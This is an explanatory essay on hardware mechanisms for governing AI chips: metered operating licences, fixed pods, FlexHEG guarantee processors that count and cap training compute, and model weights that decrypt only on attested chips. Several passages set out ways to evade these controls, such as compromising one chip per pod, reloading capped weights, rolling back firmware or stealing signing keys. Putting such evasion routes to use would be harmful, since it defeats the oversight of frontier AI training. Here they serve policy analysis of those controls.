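An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training job might use 40 per cent of that. The chip would then do 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, operations a day, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last about 29 days. A training run on the scale of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would use 500,000 of these licences. On 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 145 days and each chip would need five licences. A regulator that became worried after the run began would have four chances to stop it by refusing to issue the next licences.

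O'Gara and colleagues list things the meter could count instead of arithmetic, such as energy, data moved to and from memory, and clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Cycles are easier to count securely, but they also pass while a chip is doing very little. A hospital using its H100 at 5 per cent of full speed would take about 230 days to do 10²¹ operations. If its licence counted cycles, and the clock kept running at full speed, the hospital would need a new licence every month.

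A chip throttled to 1 per cent of its usual speed would still be of some use to one person, but useless for a service with thousands of customers. An H100 at that speed would need about 15 seconds of arithmetic to produce a thousand-token answer from a model with 32 billion weights. For training, 100,000 throttled chips would be about as useful as 1,000 at full speed.

The chip does not have to recognise what it is calculating, so the design avoids the problem that defeated Nvidia's mining limiter. For the same reason, a licence that lets a chip run a weather forecast also lets it run a forbidden training run. The regulator therefore has to judge the customer, and even lawful customers have to apply.

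### Which parts already exist

Current chips already have much of what a licensing scheme would need. The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and according to Ansari it has counters for arithmetic, memory use, power and traffic to other chips. RAND's report compares its proposal to Intel On Demand, a scheme in which Intel sold processors with locked features that customers could pay to switch on. The risk is very different, though, because a government that breaks an AI chip's lock gains computing power that nobody would sell it, while an Intel customer who breaks the lock gains a feature they could have bought.

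*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie, set out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie estimated that existing chips with fairly common security features could support it within a year. The chip would also have to refuse older firmware that lacks the licence check, or its owner could reinstall it, as RTX 3060 owners did with Nvidia's faulty driver.

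A firmware check would probably be enough to restrain a company that wants to keep its warranty and avoid court, but it would be much weaker against an owner prepared to attack the hardware. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for customers who share a cloud company's machines, and RAND notes that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for a meter, because Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults and firmware can access them.

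Petrie has also proposed building thousands of copies of the licence check into the chip's circuitry. Each block would verify licences independently and control one essential part of the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack. A sealed guarantee processor, described in the next section, would instead put all the defences in one place.

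Ansari's review rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Deployable" means a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms appear twice because their easy and hard versions get different ratings.

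| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI work when customers cooperate; measuring power use; analysing trade data | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts; export controls; duties to report large training runs |
| Near-term | Recognising AI work when customers try to hide it; checking customers' identities; locating chips by software; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial chips | Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip; wider controls on chip production |
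| Requires R&D | Counting operations securely on the chip | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of how a model was trained; guarantee processors; attestation that resists a state | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' keys to start | Limits on networking built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

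Ansari therefore rates hardware licences lower than Petrie's one-year estimate might suggest. The two judgements are compatible if Petrie's version is a first lock for cooperative customers and Ansari's is one that a determined owner can't remove. CNAS thought leading companies could harden the hardware in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, it suggested an extra precaution: using firmware updates to put early versions on chips already due to go to places with a high risk of diversion. Chips that reveal tampering, which inspectors would check periodically, would come next, followed by chips that resist it.

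### Fixed sets

The RAND paper also proposed a fixed set, a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. O'Gara and colleagues call this a pod. Its chips would store a list of their permitted partners and shut down if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip.

The idea depends on training needing much more communication between pods than inference does. Suppose two pods train copies of a model with 70 billion weights. After each step they have to exchange a correction for every weight, which comes to 140 GB at two bytes per correction. Over a link of 1 gigabit a second, the exchange takes about 19 minutes. At 400 gigabits a second, the speed of the cables between DeepSeek's servers, it takes under 3 seconds. But a chatbot's reply is only a few kilobytes. The slow link could carry about 25,000 replies of 5 kilobytes every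 second, so a pod could serve many customers while being nearly useless as part of a larger training cluster.

A limit of 1 gigabit a second is far stricter than the one on the H800, whose links ran at 1,600 gigabits a second. It also affects ordinary users less, because the links within a pod keep their full speed.

The size of the pod is harder to choose. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so they could train a model with roughly 40 billion weights. They don't have enough memory to run DeepSeek's V3, though, because its 671 billion weights take up 671 GB at one byte each. Sixteen chips could run V3, but they could also train a model with about 80 billion weights. A government that wants foreign customers to run the best open models therefore has to sell them pods that can do a fair amount of training.

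The limit would also have to be worded to cover a pod's total traffic. Ansari reports that the Commerce Department once asked for comments on allowing less than 1 gigabyte a second outside a pod. If that applied to each chip separately, a pod of 256 chips could divide up the 140 GB and send it all in about half a second.

Fixed sets are also vulnerable to a few compromised chips, which O'Gara and colleagues warn could connect pods by passing averaged corrections between them. In a cluster of 100,000 chips divided into pods of 250, an attacker might need to break only one chip per pod, or 400 in all, whereas escaping licensing would require breaking all 100,000. Fixed sets are also hard to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a sealed list doesn't allow replacements.

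As an alternative, O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on how many partners a chip can exchange data with. Each chip would check its partners' identities before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap. Encryption could enforce it, since a chip without the right key could not read the others' traffic. An adjustable cap would make repairs easier, but it would also give attackers a new target, the instruction that raises the cap.

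### Training that communicates rarely

All of this assumes that pods must exchange corrections after every step. Researchers have been working to remove that need, mostly to combine small data centres. In low-communication training, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the pods average their changes. The copies diverge between exchanges, so if exchanges are too far apart, the averaged model may be worse than one trained in the usual way.

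The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. If the two pods above did the same, they would calculate for 38 minutes and then spend 19 minutes on the exchange, so they would be calculating two thirds of the time. Compressing the corrections to a quarter of their size would cut the exchange to under five minutes and raise the time spent calculating to almost 90 per cent. With an uncompressed exchange after every ten-second step, it would be less than 1 per cent.

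In April 2026, Ansari cited start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Later runs may well have been larger. Training a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of Grok 4's total. One source in Ansari's review says it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with the frontier. Their success at a scale that one ordinary cluster would have handled more easily is weak evidence that they would work for runs thousands of times larger.

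Still, fixed sets seem unlikely to work for long. Ansari rates the on-chip version as speculative and cites research suggesting that large-scale training is possible with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Designing a new chip takes years, while programmers can improve their methods every few months, as DeepSeek did with the H800. O'Gara and colleagues expect licences to be less affected, because a meter counts a chip's work wherever its partner chips are.

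### Foster's plan for Congress

Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, designed computer chips in his earlier career as a particle physicist. In May 2025 he was planning a bill that would require chip tracking and direct regulators to write rules that stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters reported that the startup restriction would be harder to build than tracking, but Foster thought it was time to start discussing both.

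The Chip Security Act included only chip tracking, and Foster now plans a separate bill for 2027. The bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

That description leaves out who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether the rule would cover chips inside the United States. The timing of checks also matters. A chip that needs a licence only at start-up could run for months without one if its owner didn't restart it, and a check on connection would do little to control a chip that stays on a private network. RAND's meter avoids both problems because it keeps counting while the chip works.

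According to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that the Megaspeed investigation increased his colleagues' support for pressing companies to verify where their chips are. A member of Congress could easily favour that and still oppose a mechanism that stops chips from working.

### The signing key and the power to refuse

Someone who steals the key inside one H100 can impersonate that chip, but someone who steals the regulator's signing key can write licences for every chip that trusts it. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

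This objection is partly right. An offline licence is a file that the owner loads, so the design does not need a channel for outsiders to send commands to the chip. CNAS likewise says that on-chip governance does not require insecure back doors. But the signing key would be extremely valuable. Writing the matching public key into permanent memory stops a thief from replacing it, but also stops the regulator from replacing it if the signing key is stolen.

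One defence is to require signatures from several institutions. Suppose three institutions each hold a key and any two can issue a licence. If each has a 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys that year is about 0.03 per cent. The thefts might not be independent, since all three institutions could use the same faulty equipment. A state could also try to insert a weakness while the chip is being designed or made. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than physical attacks on finished chips, because one successful change would affect a whole production run.

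The opposite danger is that nobody issues licences at all. An earthquake, a cyberattack or a war could shut down the licensing office just when hospitals and armies needed their computers. If customers renew at the last moment and their renewal dates are spread evenly over 29 days, a week-long failure would slow about a quarter of all chips. It could disrupt large training runs even more, because one stalled chip can hold up thousands of others.

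Letting every customer keep a spare licence would carry them through about a month without the licensing office, but it would also give an extra month to a smuggler who buys a chip with a spare licence. Longer licences also protect honest customers from failures, but they make it take longer to stop anyone else. Short licences seem reasonable for the largest clusters, whose owners can afford backup arrangements, but they are harder to justify for a hospital with eight chips.

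Spare licences don't solve the problem of a government that refuses to renew. A country that ran its public services on licensed American chips would have to worry that any dispute with the US government could lead to a shutdown. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of any technical difficulty, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but has no power to switch them off. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments. This would make it harder for one country to cut off another if licences renewed by default and a majority had to vote to stop them. But if every renewal needed a majority, a deadlock would turn the chips off.

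### Buyers who can go elsewhere

A customer who dislikes these conditions may buy Chinese chips instead. How likely this is depends on what the customer could buy before. A Polish company that can already import unrestricted Nvidia chips would get a worse product for its money, while a company that the United States would otherwise refuse to supply would be able to buy the restricted ones.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga tries to use that difference. Under the export rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this to 200 for companies in less trusted places, but keeping the limit at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as location checks, operating licences or fixed sets. In December 2024, CNAS recommended a similar bargain, in which the Commerce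 Department would define a set of features and promise not to apply new restrictions to exported hardware that had them.

Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat any of these mechanisms. That limit is sensible, but it narrows what licences can achieve. They might make it safer to sell chips to Malaysia, while China, the country that most worries American officials, would still face an ordinary export ban. Burga also wants security features that take time or money to remove from each chip separately, which would rule out a lock that one software flaw could disable on every chip.

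The bargain works only while American chips are clearly better than the alternatives. China is spending heavily to change that, and Ansari cites a game-theoretic study finding that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's innovation. A licence requirement that every foreign buyer resented could have the same effect. Ansari also cites Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that developing and widely deploying such hardware could take up to eight years. Chinese manufacturers could use that time to catch up.

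### The chips already sold

Licences would not restrict chips that lack the licence check. A firmware update could add the check to some existing chips, but their owners would have to install it. A company that depends on Nvidia for support would probably do so, but a smuggler would refuse. The US Air Force similarly kept its PlayStations on older firmware that still allowed them to run Linux.

The number of unlicensed chips in China is very uncertain. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI estimates about two million advanced chips entered the country covertly in 2024 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the much lower estimates for 2024 given earlier. But even the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for that year could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 103 days, if all of them were as fast as H100s and worked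 in one cluster at 40 per cent of full speed.

Old unlicensed chips matter less over time if the aim is to keep China behind the leading American companies. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a frontier run two years after Grok 4's would need 25 times as much computing, and the same 140,000 chips would take about seven years to complete it. But if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, the chips would become more useful every year until they wore out, because better algorithms reduce the computing that such a model needs.

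## A sealed processor that enforces rules: FlexHEG

An operating licence applies regardless of what a chip is calculating. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a small second processor to check what the AI chip is doing. This *guarantee processor* would sit beside the chip inside a sealed enclosure and read the data and instructions going in and out. It could report on the work or block anything that breaks a rule.

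The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out an early design, and a three-part study commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025. The device is meant to replace a trusted inspector. Two rival states might each accept limits on AI if the other did too, but neither would let the other read its code, and they might not agree on a third party to read it. If both trusted the same device, it could check the work on site and disclose only whether the work complied. The design would be open source so that both sides could examine it.

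### The processor and its enclosure

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting the guarantee processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip. They think the most promising place is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because another company could make a replacement card without redesigning the AI chip. A processor there could also read the chip's memory, though a sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false readings. It would miss traffic on the faster links inside a server.

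The enclosure has to protect both processors from tampering by the owner. If the device only reports, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering, because inspectors can find the damage later. If the device enforces a rule, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can reach the guarantee processor. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the walls. Sensors detect the change in electrical resistance when the mesh is cut, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. The enclosure could then erase the secret keys or destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it.

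AI chips make this harder because they run hot and often fail. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. Technicians can't simply open a sealed box to replace a part. A larger enclosure could hold spare chips, but an attacker who broke in would get all the chips inside.

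IBM and Private Machines already sell enclosures with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current models. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate how much doing so would cost per device.

### A cap on training compute

Suppose several states agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach this cap in about 29 days.

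Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip. It can use the chip's built-in counters, the code sent to the chip, or the power the chip draws. Since these figures might be false, the processor can also recalculate a random sample of the chip's results.

Adding up the counts is harder because chips keep passing results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne's method attaches a log to everything a chip sends. With two chips and tiny numbers, it works like this:

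1. Chips A and B restart, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. A does 20 operations and sends the result to B with the log "A: 20".
3. B does 10 operations on that result, so its log becomes "A: 20, B: 10". Meanwhile A does 5 more, which brings A's own count to 25.
4. B sends its result and log back to A. A's processor now has two figures for A, 25 and 20, and keeps the higher one. It adds "B: 10" and gets a total of 35.

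If each processor had kept only a running total, processor A would have added B's 30 operations to its own 25 and got 55, counting A's first 20 operations twice.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that these logs would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips. A full record of every chip's calculations would grow by about a gigabyte a second on a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is too much for each device to store. A cap on total compute is therefore one of the easier rules to check. Checking a ban on a particular training method would require something closer to the full record, and researchers would first have to work out how thousands of processors could analyse it together.

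The count must also include work done before the run began. A company could train a model up to the cap, copy out the weights, and load them into a "new" run as if they were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or that the processor could refuse any data less than three months old. They estimate that with this delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through a series of capped runs would take at least 30 months. The processor could still accept small amounts of unexplained data, but the limit would have to be well below the 140 gigabytes that a model with 70 billion weights takes up.

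Another gap, which is harder to close, is that the log leaves out work whose results never reach the chips training the model. If a thousand chips each try to solve a maths problem and only the one that succeeds sends its answer to the training chips, the log includes that chip's work and leaves out the work of the other 999. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this exception, which could be large for models trained on their own successful answers.

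To prove compliance, the guarantee processors condense the log. For example, "A: 25, B: 10" becomes "35 in total", and then "less than 100". A processor signs the last statement with a key stored inside the enclosure, and anyone can check the signature as they would in attestation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls these signed statements receipts. The company doesn't have to reveal its code, its data or even the exact count.

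A receipt for one model does not rule out a larger model trained in secret. To rule that out, the company would have to produce receipts for everything its chips did. If a cluster could have done 10²⁶ operations in a month and the receipts cover only 7 × 10²⁵, the company has to explain the remaining 3 × 10²⁵.

The devices' response at the cap depends on how the states have set them up. If the devices only report, training can continue, but the company can no longer get a receipt showing that it stayed under the cap. If they enforce the rule, the guarantee processors stop the training. Each processor has only the counts that have reached it, so the chips may not all stop at once. But chips training one model exchange data constantly, and the logs travel with the data, so the counts are updated often.

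### Who can change the rules

A fixed cap would soon be out of date, so the guarantee processor has to accept new rules without letting the chip's owner write them. It would install an update only if enough members of a named group had signed it. For example, a treaty among seven states might require five signatures. No single state could then tighten the cap for everyone or remove it for itself, and any three could block a change. Small changes, such as moving the cap within an agreed range, could require fewer signatures than new software.

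If one government issued all the licences, it could cut off a foreign customer by itself, but with FlexHEG it would need four other states to agree. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2025 that shared control would also make promises more durable, since even a powerful state could not easily abandon the rules on its own. Five states could still combine against the other two, however, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse.

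Owners might also ignore an update they disliked. To prevent this, the device could block the chip unless it received an update every three months or so. That brings back the risk of deadlock, since three of the seven states could refuse to sign any update. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues suggests letting every chip fall back permanently on a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. That protects owners from a deadlock, but if the fallback software had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

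Dalrymple's original plan went further in protecting owners. The devices would enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, no authority would need to know who owned them, and permanent limits would prevent later updates from adding surveillance. By 2025 he and his co-authors had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't distinguish people looking for software flaws to fix from people looking for flaws to exploit. Untested enclosures would need occasional inspections, which require a list of owners and locations. A permanent ban on backdoors would need a definition of "backdoor" precise enough for a processor to apply.

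They now think the closest practical substitute is a device that checks claims but cannot force its owner to install updates. Such a device would lose much of the power to prevent violations. Even the stricter version could not constrain a state with its own chip factories forever, because the state could go back to making ordinary chips.

### Prototypes, money and time

In August 2024, developers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. This version was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype in 2025 that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, a much simpler task than reading the chip's data and enforcing a rule.

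Much of the early funding for FlexHEG came from private donors. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the 2024 grants at $4.1 million. They expected another $2 million to $10 million from Longview Philanthropy's 2025 funding call, which also covered other hardware mechanisms.

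Petrie and Aarne thought a working version would cost an outside group $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. If the parts were easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. Building them into new AI chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to change their designs and older chips would have to drop out of frontier use. Petrie and Aarne estimated that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

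They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks unrealistic, since guarantee processors were still at the research stage in Ansari's review. The review named FlexHEG as one of four investment priorities.

### The case against relying on the chip

Petrie and Aarne expect a guarantee processor to be most secure inside the AI chip itself, because signals that never leave the chip are harder to intercept or alter. Baker and colleagues, however, reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and concluded that using an AI chip to check itself faces severe, unsolved security problems.

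AI chips are complicated, and their makers compete on speed. Extra security can slow a chip down or delay its release. Baker and colleagues also found that manufacturers rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their products before release. Certification is not much reassurance either, since a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly rated Intel security module in 2020.

A treaty makes these weaknesses worse. China would have to trust that chips designed in America had no hidden flaws, and America would have to trust that China had not tampered with the chips in Chinese data centres. If someone found a flaw in the circuits, a software update usually couldn't fix it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

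The replacement cost is the strongest reason to keep the guarantee processor separate. If each one cost $1,000, replacing four million would cost $4 billion. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as an off-chip system, so their harshest criticism applies only to versions built into the AI chip. They think separate devices avoid the worst problems because designers can put security first and fit the devices to existing chips. But these devices still need protection from their owners, and the most thorough versions would require changes to the hardware around the AI chip.

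They describe six approaches that states could combine:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Clearest view of what the chip does | Flaws may mean replacing the chip |
| Devices that read traffic between chips, including FlexHEG | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can work with existing chips | Imprecise, and probably needs separate trusted computers |
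| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Violators may use a small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Relatively simple | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues do not rank these methods by certainty. Chip features might eventually give the most precise results, while methods that rely on people could be ready first, but it is unclear how well they would work. Their success depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is about 94 per cent. With a hand-picked team of 20, it falls to 18 per cent. Automating AI research could make such small teams more common.

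*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is a newer proposal that avoids processors both sides have to trust. Equipment on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. Optical splitters would let the data centre's owner see exactly what the inspectors received. The inspectors could later pick some hashes and ask for the matching data to be sent to a secure facility, which would rerun the work without showing them the data. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

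Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would do less than FlexHEG, because it is designed to catch the results of secret work as they leave the building and cannot stop the work. It also depends on guards or cameras to make sure that data cannot leave another way.

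## Model weights that open only on approved chips

Operating licences and guarantee processors restrict a chip regardless of which model it runs. A developer could instead encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. Those chips could still run anything else.

On 3 May 2024, OpenAI proposed restricting model weights to approved chips in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which is mainly about the theft of weights. People can keep some valuable secrets, such as cryptocurrency keys, offline, but a model is useful only on servers that customers can reach. The first of OpenAI's six security measures was for AI chips to prove their identity cryptographically and for the weights to stay encrypted until they reached such a chip. OpenAI added that weights could eventually be "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties". Besides stopping thieves,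 this would require somebody to decide who was authorised.

### From a locked file to a running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how such a system could work. Suppose a model has only three weights, 7, 2 and 9. The developer encrypts them by adding a secret key, 5, to each and keeping the last digit, so the stored file contains 2, 7 and 4. Real encryption is much stronger, but the steps are similar.

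1. **Attestation.** A small program called the loader starts in a protected area of the machine. The hardware signs a statement of what is running there and sends it to a key server. The statement includes a temporary public key, 33 and 3. The matching private key, 7, stays in the protected area.
2. **Key release.** The key server compares the statement with its list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it encrypts the 5 with the temporary public key. Dividing 5³ = 125 by 33 leaves 26, so it sends 26.
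3. **Decryption.** The loader divides 26⁷ by 33, which leaves 5. It subtracts 5 from each stored digit, adding 10 if the result is negative, and gets back 7, 2 and 9. Questions can now go in and answers can come out, but the weights stay inside.
4. **Erasure.** When the job ends, the machine wipes the key and the weights from its memory. To run the model again, it has to ask for the key again.

Someone who copies the stored file gets only 2, 7, 4, and someone who intercepts the key server's message gets only 26. The weights still have to be readable while the model runs, because calculating directly on encrypted numbers is too slow for large models. The scheme's security therefore depends on the protected area and the key server.

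The key server is a tempting target for attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if it runs in the developer's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login could approve their own machine. A developer can run its own key server elsewhere, but then has to build and protect it. The loader also needs checking, because whoever compiles it could add code that copies the weights or the customer's questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party compile the published source code separately and compare the results.

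### Compared with a film on a disc

Film studios have long sold encrypted copies of films, such as Blu-ray discs, that only approved players can open. Encrypted model weights work in a similar way, with some important differences.

| Step | Film on a Blu-ray disc | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Approving devices | A licensing body gives player makers secret keys | The chipmaker puts a signing key in each chip, and the key server's operator lists what it accepts |
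| Checking the device | The player's keys either work on the data on the disc or don't | The key server checks a fresh signed statement |
| Releasing the key | The player works it out from the disc | The server sends it, encrypted for one machine |
| Decryption | The player decrypts the film and sends the picture to a screen | The machine decrypts the weights and sends out only answers |
| Erasure | The player discards each scene, but the disc still works | The machine wipes the weights and has to ask for the key again |
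| Withdrawing approval | New discs can shut out a player, but old discs still play on it | The server refuses the machine's next request |

The key server gives a developer more control than a film studio has, because the developer can still refuse access after delivering the weights. Customers can also use a model without seeing its weights, whereas viewers have to see a film and can record the screen. The nearest equivalent for a model is to ask it many questions and train an imitation on the answers, which encryption does not prevent.

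But breaking one copy can be enough to defeat either lock, which is a serious weakness. Programmers broke the protection on DVDs in 1999 and on early Blu-ray discs in 2007, and unlocked films then spread to people who had never broken anything. Stolen weights could spread the same way. Section 1201 at least gives film locks legal protection, whereas it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all.

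### What Nvidia's chips protect

The industry calls this protection *confidential computing*, which means processing data in an area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read. Ordinary processors had offered it for years before Nvidia extended it to AI chips in 2023 with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). In this mode, data travels encrypted between the server's main processor and the AI chip.

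The fast links between H100s were unprotected, so a model spread over several chips had to send its data through the host computer instead, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. The chip releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Blackwell's protection covers up to eight chips, and VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends it to a rack of 72.

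Researchers disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell chip encrypts its own memory, where the weights sit while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does. *CloakLM* (2026) says both Hopper and Blackwell only control which programs can read the memory, because encrypting it would slow down every calculation. If *CloakLM* is right, someone who could read the memory directly would get the weights. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia keeps most of the relevant components closed, which makes the question hard for outsiders to settle.

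The protection slows a model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98 per cent of normal performance. But in its tests of a model with 397 billion weights, output fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent, and by 2 per cent or less in only two of the 14 settings. Even a 7.5 per cent loss is a small sacrifice to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

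### Who says they use it

Most developers that have announced such systems want to protect customers' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running them. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere began offering a version of its service in which Cohere itself cannot see customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Customers often have to trust some of these protections without verifying them. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Google's system is hard to verify because its code is closed.

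Google comes closest to using this mechanism to protect frontier weights outside its own buildings. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's Gemini models running on Blackwell chips at customers' own sites. In the announcement, NVIDIA mainly promises that customers' questions and training data will stay private. IT-Online, reporting on an earlier stage of the project, said the technology also protects sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access.

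Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) said the company was working on a system in which only a small trusted loader could decrypt the weights, but called the work early. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The company redacts details of its current protections from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses the loader.

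OpenAI has published less about weights since its 2024 proposal. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option, in development, to store customers' content under keys that only they hold, but does not mention confidential computing. Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds privacy systems, called such technology an "open area of exploration" in the summary of a 2026 talk (*Improving Safety with Privacy*). Neither document claims that OpenAI's weights open only on approved chips.

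### Preventing theft and granting permission

The same mechanism can protect a developer from theft or control who may run a model, depending on what the key server checks. If the server checks only that the chip is genuine and runs the approved loader, any customer with such a chip can run the model but not copy it. If it also checks that the chip belongs to an approved customer, the developer can choose who runs the model, and a government could tell the developer whom to approve.

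In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It lets a developer set conditions for decrypting weights on someone else's machines and withdraw access later. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive as saying, "WCM protects the model from the customer." The company says it tested the exchange that unlocks the weights on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence, so it tests the logic but not the hardware.

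The more often machines must request the key, the sooner a developer can cut off unwanted users, but the sooner legitimate customers also lose access if the key server fails. Operating licences involve the same trade-off.

In its 2025 post, Anthropic also suggests that the loader might one day run only requests signed by a safety classifier, a program that looks for dangerous uses. It mentions letting other parties run independent key servers too, so the developer might not be the only one deciding.

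### Who gets onto the list

Critics can reasonably worry that approved-chip lists favour large chipmakers and cloud companies. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that Nvidia had the only large-scale option for confidential computing on AI chips, and that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered it on H100s for regular use. Smaller companies are catching up. CoreWeave, for example, says it plans to offer it on Nvidia's Rubin chips. But the big companies still largely set the rules. In the summary of the 2025 talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan warned that vendors and clouds were writing the protocols "with limited input from the broader security community".

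Chipmakers could also use the lists to protect their prices. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia might benefit from hardware that keeps gaming cards out of data centres, where its licence already forbids their use. A list that left out gaming cards would help enforce that ban for every model that used the list.

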